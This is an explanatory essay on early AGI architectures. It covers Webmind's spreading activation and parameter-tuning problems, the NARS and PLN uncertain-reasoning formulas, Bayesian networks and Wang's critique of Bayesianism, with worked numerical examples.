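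As described so far, Webmind was a semantic network, the kind of system that Yudkowsky called poisonous. It resembled a neural network in how activation spread along its links.

### One round of spreading

A program with millions of nodes needs a way to choose which to process next. In Webmind, each node had an importance, roughly a weighted average of its recent activation, and nodes with higher importance got more processor time. According to Goertzel (2001), in *Webmind*, the formula also took account of how useful recent work on the node had been.

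A simplified version with invented numbers shows the principle. Take four nodes: "bank", "loan", "interest rate" and "river". "Bank" has a link of strength 0.6 to "loan" and one of 0.2 to "river", and "loan" has a link of strength 0.5 to "interest rate". The system has just read the word "bank", so that node has an activation of 1, while "loan" has 0.2 left over from earlier. In each round a node keeps half of its activation and adds whatever arrives, which is the sender's activation multiplied by the strength of the link. For "loan" this gives

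(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.7

A node's new importance is the average of its old importance and its new activation. If every node starts with an importance of 0.2, one round has these results:

| Node | Activation before | Activation after | Importance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Loan | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Interest rate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| River | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

"Loan" now has the highest importance, so the system works on it first, although the word it read was "bank". In the second round, "interest rate" keeps 0.05 and receives 0.35 from "loan", which raises it to 0.4, above "river" at 0.2. "Bank" has no link to "interest rate", but activation has reached it through "loan".

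Webmind answered queries in much the same way. It made a node for the query, let activation spread from there, and after a time returned the nodes where most of it had collected. Goals also had nodes, which passed activation to procedures that had helped achieve those goals before.

### Halos

Webmind used spreading activation for attention and for finding and recording associations, and the team eventually wrote a separate process for the second use. In this process, a node sent out small messages marked with its own identity so that the system would not confuse them with other traffic. After the messages had spread for a while, the system collected them and noted how many had reached each of the other nodes.

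Suppose that "bank" sends out 100 messages, which divide between its two links in proportion to their strengths. Then 75 go to "loan" and 25 to "river", and 30 of the 75 move on to "interest rate", leaving 45 at "loan". These three nodes form the halo of "bank", and the system adds links from "bank" to "loan", "interest rate" and "river" with strengths of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25.

The new link to "interest rate" records that the two are associated but not how. Webmind's reasoning module used such links as hints. If one node was in another's halo, or if both were important at the same time, the module looked for a logical relation between them. It needed such hints because a million nodes form about 500 billion pairs, too many for any program to examine.

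Webmind also built Hebbian-style links between things that tended to occur together in time. Another mechanism built links by combining Hebbian learning with probabilistic inference.

Goertzel thought the passing patterns of activity were more useful than any final state, so Webmind, unlike a Hopfield network, did not have to settle into one. This avoided one fault of the four-unit example, which turned a triangular light bulb back into a round one. Activation from "triangular" and "light bulb" together might well reach "pyramid", supplying the substitute that Yudkowsky's account of the image requires. But spreading activation cannot determine that the pyramid should replace the bulb's shape and leave the glass unchanged. A separate process in Webmind combined important nodes into new ones, so activation could influence which nodes were combined but could not combine them.

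### A level between neurons and rules

Goertzel began his case for this mixture by criticizing both schools. He thought neural network researchers portrayed the brain as unrealistically unstructured and left almost everything to learning, while researchers who wrote rules portrayed the mind as unrealistically orderly. He also thought the rule writers missed the main point about rules, which is that the ability to think of new ones for new situations matters much more than any particular set.

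He therefore looked for a level of organization larger than the neuron and smaller than the abstract rule. He was impressed by research on neural modules, clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons that each do one job. One might detect edges in the visual field, and another might help conjugate verbs. Modules seemed to him low-level enough to organize themselves and high-level enough to have a clear meaning, so he modeled Webmind's nodes on them.

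Goertzel partly conceded that the biology behind this was uncertain. The columns of cells on which many such ideas rest occur only in the primary areas of the cortex, so other areas may be organized differently. A more basic difficulty is that clusters of neurons consist of neurons, so if the clusters can carry out mental processes, a large enough network of simple units could contain such clusters without anyone programming them.

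Goertzel believed that formal reasoning could in principle arise entirely from simple neural network dynamics, and called this a fine approach "given that you have a very long time to wait". He saw hand-written rules of inference as a shortcut. His argument for the middle level was therefore about efficiency, and cheaper computing could weaken it.

In one of Goertzel's examples, engineers had found that training several small networks and connecting them worked better for reading printed characters than training one large network. One small network might learn only to spot strokes that hang below the line. Goertzel wrote that people still had to design these divisions. A network that learned to divide itself up this way would have changed his mind, and he said it would be "a very impressive system". Anthropic's researchers found a small case of a network doing this for itself in Claude 3.5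 Haiku, which has separate paths for addition.

### How different the two kinds of representation are

Goertzel also argued that people exaggerate the difference between symbolic and connectionist systems. On the usual account, a symbolic program keeps the meaning of a concept in one place, such as a rule, while a network spreads it over many connections. He gave a counterexample from each side.

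The symbolic example is a semantic network with a node for "floor". If people have written all the node's links, its meaning does seem to be in one place. When the program adds links by its own reasoning, the meaning spreads over the network, although the label stays at one node. Suppose the program stores the facts that people walk on floors and that people can walk only on solid things. It can then infer a link from "floor" to "solid" and later use that link to derive others. Its information about floors now depends on its information about walking, people and solidity, each of which depends on further nodes.

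The other example is a Hopfield network, where each memory is a pattern over all the units. A single link still has its own meaning. A large positive weight means the two units are on together in many of the stored patterns, and a large negative weight means they rarely are. In typical applications, each unit also stands for something recognizable.

The examples show that a system can have both kinds of meaning at once, but they do not fully answer Yudkowsky's objection to semantic networks, which was that nobody could recover the meaning of the nodes if someone scrambled their names. Adding links through reasoning does not solve this, because links between meaningless names are also meaningless. This problem is one reason Goertzel wanted Webmind to connect its words to files and numbers that it could examine directly.

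He admitted that there were extremes, such as logic programs, in which little meaning is spread out, and networks trained by backpropagation, whose links are much harder to interpret. He thought that the most valuable techniques on each side were those closest to the other. For connectionism this judgment now looks wrong, since the most capable programs of 2026 come from the extreme he rated lowest. His claim that the line between the two sides is blurred has better support. The activity for Texas that researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a fairly local meaning in a system that nobody designed to have local meanings.

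### Minsky's case for using both

Marvin Minsky, whose book with Papert had exposed the limits of simple networks, had reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990), he called the choice between the two approaches "simply a wrong question". Symbolic programs could search systematically and keep track of goals within goals, but they coped badly with exceptions and with problems where many weak influences combine. Networks were good at recognizing patterns and retrieving knowledge, but poor at parsing sentences or analyzing causes.

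Minsky's main argument was that a mind needs several representations of the same thing, because one that relies on a single scheme cannot recover when the scheme fails. A person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, recall the feel of handing something over, and guess why Mary did it. If one line of thought gets stuck, another can continue. Similarity also depends on what a person is trying to do. Two armchairs with the same shape and very different weights are alike for someone who wants to sit down, but not for someone who has to carry them upstairs. Minsky concluded that even a network with no obvious structure has a built-in assumption about which things are alike, and that no single assumption would suit every purpose.

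Minsky blamed both schools for imitating physics and told them to learn from biology instead. Yudkowsky made the same complaint eleven years later. Minsky's solution was to have managers that would switch between methods as each succeeded or failed. Goertzel drew a different lesson, because he thought Minsky's approach made the mind too much like a society, when a mind is far more coherent. In Webmind, all the methods worked on the same nodes and links, and activation and a few central controllers were supposed to coordinate them.

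Minsky's list of things that networks do badly is out of date, since language models parse sentences and write programs. His diagnosis was better, as he blamed the failures on weak architecture, particularly the lack of an adequate short-term memory. A transformer has something like that memory because it can refer back to everything in its current input.

### From a uniform network to modules

Webmind became less like a neural network with each version. In 1994 Goertzel used Haskell to write a small network of programs that recognized patterns in one another. It did nothing interesting, and he concluded that he needed a much larger and more varied network. The first real Webmind, in 1997, was a network of nodes and links in Java, with wandering programs that created more nodes and links.

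*Webmind's Digital Environment*, a manuscript by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, describes Ben's earlier trials of supercomputers. A Cray was fast, but its processors all had to do the same thing at the same time, which he found "great for doing math, but not so great for doing mind". A Connection Machine's processors could work independently, but it was awkward to program and not much faster than a network of good personal computers. He settled on the network, so the team had to make ordinary machines behave like one large parallel computer.

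This turned out to be a very big job in itself. By late summer 1998 the team had also concluded that a small set of general-purpose nodes and wanderers would not work with the memory and processing power available. They divided the system into a core and a set of modules for reasoning, language and other functions, each with its own types of node. By mid-1999 the modules had outgrown the core, which the team then rewrote from scratch. They finished version 0.5, the first with all the modules, at the start of 2001.

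The team was already planning to divide the engine further. They estimated that about 80% of its mental processes did not need nodes of every kind to mix freely, and began moving those processes into separate, faster programs. The rest, which Goertzel considered the smartest, would stay in a central "attentional focus". The team also kept changing the rules for nodes and links in response to experiments, until the rules looked "progressively less and less like straightforward neural net equations".

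This history is good evidence that a fairly uniform network of hand-designed nodes did not work on the computers of 1998. It is much weaker evidence against uniform networks in general, because Webmind was never a trained network. Programmers wrote the instructions its nodes followed, and no procedure adjusted the whole system to reduce its errors. A team that gets poor results from such a network can do little except write more specialized code.

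### Hundreds of parameters

Version 0.5 had millions of nodes, billions of links and dozens of kinds of processing. It was too slow for most products and needed too many machines. It also had hundreds of parameters that interacted in complicated ways, so the team found it very difficult to tune.

The fraction of activation that a node keeps, one half in the worked example, is a parameter of this kind. At 0.9, "bank" would still have an activation of 0.9 after one round, and old topics would linger. At 0.1, its activation would drop to 0.1, and the system might lose the topic of the text it was reading. Other parameters might control how fast importance fades or how many messages a node sends.

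Such settings interact because all the modules compete for the same attention. If links from the language module are on average twice as strong as those from the reasoning module, language nodes will collect more activation and take processor time away from reasoning, even when the system doesn't need more language processing. Goertzel noted that different types of link set their weights in different ways and had to be "treated fairly". A change that helps one module can therefore harm another. With 300 parameters, there are 44,850 pairs that might interact.

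The team also had trouble finding the causes of bad results. Each test took so long that automatic tuning was impractical. The programmers were still fixing bugs while they adjusted the parameters, so a bad result might come from a bug or a poor setting.

Critics told Goertzel that Webmind had too many parameters and would take forever to get working, which he admitted was "a bit of a worry". His answer was to tune each module separately, then use those values as a starting point for the whole system. In his experience so far, the best values for a module alone were usually at least acceptable when it worked with the others. That may have been true of the combinations the team had tried, but he also said that the system's inefficiency had kept them from testing all its processes in realistic situations or in interesting combinations, which would have shown whether his answer worked.

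Even a neural network with billions of weights avoids this problem, because backpropagation finds out how to change all the weights at once. To learn how a small change in each of 300 parameters would affect the engine's performance, the Webmind team would have to run it once as it stood and once more for each parameter. If a run took an hour, a single round of adjustments would take more than twelve days. Backpropagation gets the same information for every weight from one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Together, the two passes take only a few times as long as the forward pass alone, and the time per weight hardly changes as the network grows.

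To work this way, a system needs a single measure of error and parts whose output changes smoothly when a weight changes. Webmind had something like this measure, since Goertzel planned for users to rate its answers. But a rating does not show which of several hundred settings caused a bad answer. Many of the engine's steps were also all-or-nothing, such as creating a node, deleting one or running a procedure, so small changes to a setting would often have no effect until one suddenly had a large effect.

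People also choose some settings of trained networks by hand, such as the number of layers and the step size, and a bad choice can ruin a long training run. But training leaves people far fewer of these decisions, and it adjusts the rest of the system to fit them. It also suits the kind of computer that Goertzel had rejected, in which all the processors do the same thing at once, because most of the work is the same arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Webmind's nodes and wanderers each had their own job, so they could not take much advantage of such hardware.

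Other critics said that Webmind was too symbolic. Goertzel replied that it could do anything a more neural system could. Its procedures were networks of simple logical operators that fed one another and learned by Hebbian and evolutionary methods, and he could replace the operators with artificial neurons if there were ever a reason to. In 2001 he called the difference "fairly insubstantial". He may be right about what such a network can compute, but smooth units have a practical advantage over logical ones because backpropagation can train them.

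### The end of the company

Goertzel (2001) writes in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* that Webmind Inc. closed on 2 April 2001. Shortly before its expected bankruptcy filing, the company said in a statement that the engine had been due for completion in mid-2002. Goertzel blamed the closure on the collapse in the market for technology start-ups, which also ruined many firms that had nothing to do with AI.

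The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence against the design. The state of version 0.5 is better evidence, because the team had reached it before the money ran out. After three years of full-time work, Goertzel estimated that 85 to 90% of the necessary code existed, and that most of what remained was testing, tuning, teaching and making the program faster. Those were the parts that had gone worst, so an estimate based on finished code was bound to make the engine look closer to completion than it was. Nobody can know whether another year or two would have been enough.

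### Novamente, OpenCog and Hyperon

In 2001 Goertzel, Pennachin and others from the Webmind team started a successor project, Novamente, which kept the design but changed the software. Some of Novamente's code became the basis of OpenCog, an open-source project that began in 2008. In the early 2020s Goertzel and his colleagues began rebuilding OpenCog as OpenCog Hyperon. In each of these projects, several methods of learning and reasoning work together on a shared store of nodes and links.

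Spreading activation survived in OpenCog in a different form, which treats attention as a kind of money. Nodes earn it by being useful and pay rent while they remain in the system's focus. The program keeps separate accounts for short-term importance, which governs processor time, and long-term importance, which governs what stays in memory. In a 2009 paper on these "economic attention networks", Matthew Iklé, Joel Pitt, Goertzel and George Sellman compared them with attractor neural networks and tested how well they could recall stored patterns. Limiting the total supply of attention eases one of Webmind's difficulties, because a module with strong links can gain attention only at the expense of other nodes. The programmers still have to set how much nodes earn and how much rent they pay.

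Goertzel has come to treat trained networks as a major component of a general AI system, though not its core. In 2001 he said that Webmind could have used feedforward networks to find patterns between inputs and outputs, but that his team had found other methods more efficient. By 2023, in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, he argued that large language models could be significant parts of a human-level system, although improving them step by step was not a practical way to build one. He still gave them that role in Hyperon in 2025, where neural networks would handle language and recognize patterns while logical inference and evolutionary learning worked alongside them on the shared store.

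Many current AI systems are also mixtures, but with the roles reversed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a trained network reads the code and decides what to change, and ordinary software supplies its tools. No version of Novamente, OpenCog or Hyperon has matched the range of a leading language model. Goertzel's projects have had a tiny fraction of the money and computing power, so the comparison is not a fair test of the two ideas. Still, in the more than twenty years since Webmind closed, with far better hardware, Goertzel and his colleagues have not shown that their separately designed parts can together produce general intelligence.

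## Uncertain reasoning without Bayesian networks

In Webmind, spreading activation could indicate that two nodes were related, and the reasoning module then had to determine how. It derived a new link from two existing ones and gave it a strength and a confidence. The calculations had to handle uncertain and conflicting information that arrived continually from news and price feeds. Bayesian networks were the leading tool for such problems in 2001, but Goertzel's team rejected them and experimented with two alternatives, Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) and their own Probabilistic Term Logic.

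Goertzel thought that a mind needs reasoning largely because it forgets. A program that has read thousands of reports about birds cannot keep them all, so it keeps "birds fly" and discards the reports. If it has also kept "flying objects can fall", it can infer that birds can fall, even with no record of a bird falling. A mind with a complete memory could look the answer up. Reasoning was therefore one part of Webmind, whereas it is the center of some other AI systems.

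### Two numbers for every belief

A program that discards its observations needs some record of how many there were. Wang's solution was to attach two numbers to each belief. NARS is a term logic, so a typical belief links two terms, as in "crows are black things". Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, writes *w* for the total amount of evidence about the statement and *w*⁺ for the part that supports it. The two numbers are

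frequency = *w*⁺ / *w*

confidence = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

where *k* is a constant, here 1. If the system has seen ten crows and nine were black, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. After a single black crow, the frequency is 1 and the confidence only 0.5. After 10,000 black crows the frequency is still 1, but the confidence is 0.9999. It never reaches 1 for anything learned from experience, so the system can always revise such a belief.

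Confidence measures how little the next piece of evidence could change the frequency, though it is easy to mistake for the probability that the frequency is right. If nine of ten observed crows are black, another black crow would raise the frequency to 10/11, and a crow of a different color would lower it to 9/11. The difference between those values, 1/11, is one minus the confidence.

Suppose that a second source has seen four other crows, three of them black. In a step Wang calls revision, NARS adds up the evidence, which gives twelve black crows out of fourteen, a frequency of about 0.86 and a confidence of about 0.93. The result is closer to the belief with more evidence, and the order of the beliefs makes no difference. Confidence rises even though the sources disagree, because it measures only the amount of evidence.

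If the two sources had seen some of the same crows, adding the totals would count those crows twice. NARS does not record enough detail to separate out the overlap, so it keeps whichever belief has the higher confidence. Without such a precaution, a belief in a large network could lead to a chain of conclusions that is then counted as new evidence for the original belief.

To choose between options, the system combines the two numbers into what Wang calls an expectation:

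expectation = confidence × (frequency − 0.5) + 0.5

With no evidence, the expectation that the next crow will be black is 0.5. One black crow raises it to 0.75, and 10,000 raise it to almost exactly 1. A larger *k* keeps the expectation near 0.5 for longer, which makes the system more cautious. Wang calls *k* a "personality parameter" and says it has no best value.

### From doves to birds

NARS can also generalize. Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a paper that dates from 1993, works through a small example with *k* set to 2. A user enters two statements, that about 90% of doves fly and that doves are birds, each with a confidence of 0.9. The induction rule concludes that birds fly, and copies the frequency of 0.9 from the doves. It measures the evidence by multiplying the frequency of "doves are birds" by both confidences:

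1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

The confidence is therefore 0.81 / (0.81 + 2), or about 0.29. The same statements about swans lead to the same conclusion. Revision combines the two results, leaving the frequency at 0.9 and raising the confidence to about 0.45.

Next the user adds that penguins are birds and that no penguin flies. Induction produces a third version of "birds fly", with a frequency of 0. The combined frequency is

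(0.81 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0) / 2.43 = 0.6

and the confidence rises to about 0.55. In ordinary logic, a single flightless bird refutes the claim that all birds fly. In NARS the penguins weaken the general belief without destroying it, which is closer to how people treat exceptions.

The final 0.6 is a poor estimate of the share of birds that can fly, because the rule gives each kind of bird the same weight. Penguins count for as much as doves, even if there are a thousand doves for every penguin. Equal weighting is easier to defend when the population numbers are unavailable. But even when they are available, NARS has no simple way to represent them, because it records uncertainty about the relations between terms but not about how common each term is.

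### Probabilistic Term Logic

Jeff Pressing, a physicist and cognitive scientist at Webmind, worked with Goertzel on an alternative that does use this information. Probabilistic Term Logic kept the links and the chaining through a shared term, but took its arithmetic from probability theory. The public chapters of *Digital Intuition* do not give the formulas. The system grew into Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the subject of a 2008 book, and Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, gives the standard PLN formula for deduction. To get from A to C through B, the program computes

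P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + (1 − P(B | A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C | B)) / (1 − P(B))

The first product covers the As that are Bs, and the rest of the formula covers the As that are not. For example, a wildlife park might have 1,000 animals, of which 200 are birds and 220 can fly. If 90% of the park's birds can fly and 60% of the animals at its pond are birds, the formula can be used to estimate how many of the pond animals can fly.

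The birds contribute 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Since 180 of the 220 flyers are birds, the other 40 are among the 800 animals that are not birds, so 5% of those animals fly. The pond animals that are not birds therefore contribute 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, and the answer is 0.56.

This assumes that birds at the pond are as likely to fly as birds elsewhere in the park, and likewise for the other animals. If all the pond birds are penguins, the true figure is closer to 0.02. Goertzel admits the assumption is crude but says PLN can use a different one when there is reason to.

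The version of NARS that Goertzel compares with PLN also gives a frequency of 0.56 here, but partly by coincidence. If half of the park's other animals could fly instead of 5%, the PLN answer would rise to 0.74, but the NARS frequency would stay at 0.56 because its formula uses only the 60% and the 90%.

For induction, PLN first reverses a link with Bayes' theorem and then applies deduction. Suppose the program has no figure for how many of the park's birds fly, but has data showing that the park has 20 doves and that 90% of them fly. Reversing "doves are birds" gives the share of birds that are doves, which is 10%. The deduction formula then assumes that the other birds fly at the same rate as all the animals that are not doves, 202 out of 980. The result is that about 28% of the park's birds can fly. From the same doves, NARS gets 90% with low confidence, which happens to be correct. PLN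 relies more on data about animals in general, so one unusual kind of bird distorts its estimate less, but the estimate is also slower to reflect how much birds differ from other animals.

The probability of a single term also depends on the context. Goertzel points out that "cat" is more probable than "hydrogen atom" in everyday human life but much less probable in physics. PLN therefore has to specify a context before it can do much reasoning, while NARS can often reason without specifying one.

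In the 2024 paper, Goertzel found that the two systems often agree closely on strength multiplied by confidence when the term probabilities are very uncertain. The agreement disappears when those probabilities are known with little uncertainty. In the pond example, if both premises have a confidence of 0.9, the product is about 0.44 in both systems. The agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because Goertzel first simplified the PLN formula by dropping the part that contains the term probabilities. He also calls the analysis heuristic.

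Neither system had proved clearly better within Webmind by 2001, when its staff were still experimenting with both. In 2008, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues reported in *Probabilistic Logic Networks* that practical use of PLN was still at an early stage. By then they had given reasoning a larger role, describing logic, broadly understood, as the framework beneath all forms of cognition and proposing AI systems "with uncertain inference at their core". Wang had always wanted to build a mind by extending a single core technique, and he intended NARS to be that core, but Webmind had used it as a component. In a February 2026 update to his introduction to the field, Wang still listed NARS among the active projects, alongside ChatGPT.

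### How a Bayesian network computes

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows connect variables, usually from causes to effects. Each variable has a table with its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose that a company's share price may jump because of a takeover offer or because the whole market has risen. An offer is current on 1% of days, the market rises on 30%, and neither affects the other. The network has an arrow from each of them to the price. The table for the price gives the chance of a jump in each of the four cases, and these are the results over 100,000 days:

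| Takeover offer | Market rise | Days | Chance of a jump | Days with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| Yes | No | 700 | 90% | 630 |
| No | Yes | 29,700 | 20% | 5,940 |
| No | No | 69,300 | 2% | 1,386 |

The price jumps on 8,241 days, and there is an offer on 915 of them, so seeing a jump raises the probability of an offer from 1% to about 11%. If the program then learns that the market rose, that leaves only the 285 days with an offer and the 5,940 without one, and the probability drops to under 5%. The rising market already accounts for the jump, so there is less reason to infer a takeover. A rule that follows one link at a time can easily miss this, since no arrow runs between the market and the offer.

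Leaving out arrows greatly reduces the number of probabilities a Bayesian network must store. Thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion possible combinations, and a full table would need a probability for each. If no variable has more than two arrows pointing to it, the network needs at most four numbers per variable, or 120 in all. People can supply these numbers, or a program can estimate them by counting, but only the second method involves statistical learning.

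### Why Webmind did not use one

Goertzel and Wang's main complaint about standard Bayesian networks was speed. They wrote that such a network has to update everything when one new piece of information arrives. Webmind, with millions of nodes, could not recompute all its beliefs after every headline. A step in NARS or Probabilistic Term Logic uses a few links to produce one or more new ones. The system can take these steps wherever its attention is and stop whenever it runs out of time.

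This complaint has a real basis. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large network. But new evidence does not always change every probability. Until the price jumps, news about the market does not affect the probability of an offer, and a program can determine this from the arrows. In networks shaped like trees, updating takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables. By 2001 there were also approximate methods that gave good estimates instead of exact answers.

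The local rules save time partly by leaving out information. A deduction about pond animals goes wrong if the birds there are penguins, and the program may not use that fact even if it is stored a few links away. In a Bayesian network with a variable for the kind of bird, the fact would affect the answer automatically. Webmind's designers accepted such errors in return for speed, which was reasonable for their purpose, but they had not shown how often the errors would matter.

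The shape of the network was a more basic problem. The arrows of a Bayesian network must not form a loop, but Webmind was full of loops. Two similar nodes were linked in both directions, and some links pointed to other links. Webmind also created nodes all the time. Adding a variable to a Bayesian network means choosing its arrows, giving it a table of probabilities, and changing the tables of the variables it points to. In a self-organizing mind, where many processes add and delete nodes independently, something would have to keep repairing the network.

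These are good reasons not to use one Bayesian network as the shared memory of a whole mind, but they don't apply to small networks used as components. Webmind had separate methods for numerical data, and a network like the one for share prices could have been another of them.

### Wang's case against Bayesianism

Wang objected to more than the networks. By the Bayesian approach, he meant any system that represents its beliefs as one probability distribution and learns by applying Bayes' theorem to new evidence. He argued that such a system can start with much richer knowledge than it can acquire later. The initial probabilities, or prior, may reflect statistics, expert guesses and half-remembered examples. Afterwards, a piece of evidence has to meet three conditions:

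- It must be definitely true or false, so "about 90% of doves fly" does not qualify.
- It must be a proposition to which the system has already given a probability, which excludes new concepts.
- That probability must be above zero, because the theorem would otherwise divide by zero.

A generalization known as Jeffrey's rule removes the first condition by letting the system set the probability of a proposition to any new value and adjust the other probabilities to fit. Wang replied that this discards the old opinion, which should be combined with the new one. Suppose a program has recorded 1,000 deliveries from a supplier, 900 of them on time, and a customer reports that two of the four deliveries they have seen were on time. If the program used Jeffrey's rule to adopt the customer's figure, the probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Adding up the evidence gives 902 out of 1,004, or about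 0.9.

Wang's second complaint is that a single probability does not record how much evidence is behind it, and the program needs this information to combine the opinions properly. A probability of 0.5 may mean that the system has no evidence, or that it has thousands of observations divided evenly. Wang repeated the conclusion in *The limitation of Bayesianism* (2004) that one probability for each belief is not enough when a system has to revise its beliefs.

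### What Bayesians can reply

Instead of using a single number, Bayesians can treat the supplier's long-run rate of punctual deliveries as unknown and give a probability to each possible rate. This distribution narrows as deliveries accumulate, so it records the amount of evidence. The program would then treat the customer's report as four more observations and would not need Jeffrey's rule.

Wang discussed a version of this reply by Peter Cheeseman, a defender of probability in AI, who had said that a standard deviation could show how far expectations might change. Wang objected that if a test always gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero whether there have been ten tests or a thousand. That is true of the results, but the Bayesian reply works on this point because the relevant quantity is the spread of the distribution over possible success rates. If all rates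 are equally likely at the start, the standard deviation of that distribution is about 0.24 after one success and about 0.01 after a hundred in a row.

The two approaches are in fact closer than the dispute suggests. In terms of evidence, Wang's expectation is

(*w*⁺ + *k*/2) / (*w* + *k*)

With *k* = 2 and nine black crows out of ten, this is 10/12, or about 0.83. A Bayesian who starts with all rates equally likely gets the same figure, by a rule that goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century. Other values of *k*, Wang's personality parameter, correspond to other priors. For simple counts, then, his two numbers contain the same information as a Bayesian distribution. The systems differ more in their rules for deriving one belief from others, such as the step from doves to birds.

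Bayesians can also meet the condition about zero by never giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that evidence might bear on. New concepts are harder, because a Bayesian can reserve some probability for "none of the above" but cannot say what that hypothesis predicts. In practice, statisticians check whether a model fits and replace it when it does not, but they cannot derive the replacement from Bayes' theorem. One theoretical answer is Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable hypothesis from the start, but nobody can carry out the calculation. Bayesians also disagree about how to choose a prior, one of the disputes covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*.

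The best-known positive argument for probability is a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which Goertzel and colleagues give as their main reason for building PLN on probability. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its negation, that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and of A given B, and that equivalent information leads to the same conclusion whatever order it arrives in. He showed that any measure with these properties can be rescaled into a probability.

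Cox's conclusion does not apply to NARS, because Cox assumed that a single number measures plausibility. His theorem also guarantees only that a consistent set of probabilities exists, and that set may be far too large to store or may fit the world badly. Goertzel and colleagues accepted Cox's argument but agreed with Wang that the standard Bayesian approach has no generally workable way to measure confidence. They also criticized its priors as often unjustified. PLN therefore uses ranges of probabilities, with rules of thumb, some inspired by Wang, where the mathematics is too difficult.

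This seems a sensible division. Wang was right that a mind that keeps only one number per belief cannot learn properly, and that Bayes' theorem does not produce new concepts. But NARS does not get its concepts from its truth values either, and he does not show that probability is the wrong way to weigh evidence once the concepts exist.

### Probability in the seed AI texts

Seed AI had no equivalent of NARS. The 1998 contents list contrasted "grounding" with "symbols and stochastics". Yudkowsky's other writing from the period suggests that a grounded concept has imagery behind it that the program can inspect and change, which a symbol lacks. "Stochastics" most likely referred to methods that reach a result through chance or statistical fit, without anyone having worked out the steps. He still accepted chance as a tool, since his codic cortex was to rely partly on random inputs.

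Some of Yudkowsky's early reasoning about goals used probability without any data. In the late 1990s he wanted an AI to work out for itself what was worth doing. If nothing had any value, all its choices would be worth zero, so that possibility could not favor one choice over another. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a certain goal is worth 100 and a 99% chance that nothing is worth anything. Pursuing the goal has an expected value of 1, and doing nothing has an expected value of 0. Any chance above zero leads to the same choice, so nobody needs to estimate it. The argument doesn't help an AI choose between rival goals, because that choice depends on the size of the probabilities.

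*Creating Friendly AI* (2001) gave Bayes' theorem a more definite job. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat what its programmers told it about its goals as evidence of what the goals should be, and not as a final definition. To put invented numbers on this, say that the AI gives a probability of 0.5 to a proposed goal being right. The programmers endorse it, which they would do 95% of the time if it were right and 10% of the time if it were wrong. The probability rises to

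(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.90

If the programmers later say they made a mistake, their statement is further evidence, which gives the AI a reason to accept the correction. Yudkowsky also thought Bayes' theorem could replace pleasure and pain. When an action brings the expected result, the AI becomes surer that the action leads to that result and so more inclined to repeat it, while a failure has the opposite effect.

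In both uses, Bayes' theorem is only one component. Someone or something else has to supply the possible goals and actions and estimate how often programmers endorse a bad goal. The theorem combines these estimates but does not create the concepts the AI uses to state them.

### Bayes as a standard for minds

By 2003, when he published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, Yudkowsky had clearly come to see Bayesian reasoning as a standard for every mind. He compared Bayes' theorem to thermodynamics, which limits how much work any engine can get from a difference in temperature. He thought the theorem similarly limits how much any reasoner can learn from a piece of evidence. Knowing these limits is not enough to design an engine or a reasoner.

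The idea drew heavily on the work of the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, he argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to physical causes. On this view, probability theory extends logic to uncertain statements, and it applies to a single observation as much as to a million records.

A standard of this kind is different from statistical learning, which is a way of building a system. Trained networks and hand-written programs may each meet the standard well or badly. In *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), Yudkowsky described a way to measure this by scoring a forecaster with the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Using natural logarithms, a forecaster who always says 70% has an average score of about -0.61, while one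 who always says 90% has an average score of about -0.76. The true probability, 70%, gives the best average score.

Developers use essentially the same rule in the main training of a language model, where the penalty depends on the probability the model gave the next word. Training therefore pushes the model toward accurate probabilities for text like its training data, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' theorem into it. The model may still be badly overconfident about other kinds of text or after further training. But a Bayesian standard does not by itself count against a trained core, so Yudkowsky had no new reason to exclude one when he adopted that standard.

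## Machine learning as one module of Webmind

Webmind also contained ordinary machine learning programs, which find patterns in data that people have prepared for them. The company depended on them for income because it had to sell products while the engine was unfinished. These products are the closest thing to a test of Goertzel's view that learning from data is only part of a mind.

### Pattern-finding as a small part of the mind

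In *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel used "machine learning" and "data mining" interchangeably. His example was BACON, a program that searches scientific data for algebraic laws. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, claimed that four or five hours of BACON corresponded to no more than one human scientific lifetime. Hofstadter suggested about one second of a scientist's work, which Goertzel thought was much closer to the truth.

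BACON's rediscovery of Kepler's third law shows why the estimates could differ so much. The program starts with each planet's distance from the sun and the length of its year, and tries combinations of the two until it finds one that is the same for every planet. If the Earth's distance and year are both 1, Jupiter's are 5.20 and 11.86. The cube of 5.20 and the square of 11.86 are both about 141, so the ratio of distance cubed to time squared is 1 for both planets. Finding this ratio is fairly easy once somebody has chosen the two quantities to compare, but choosing them was a large part of Kepler's achievement.

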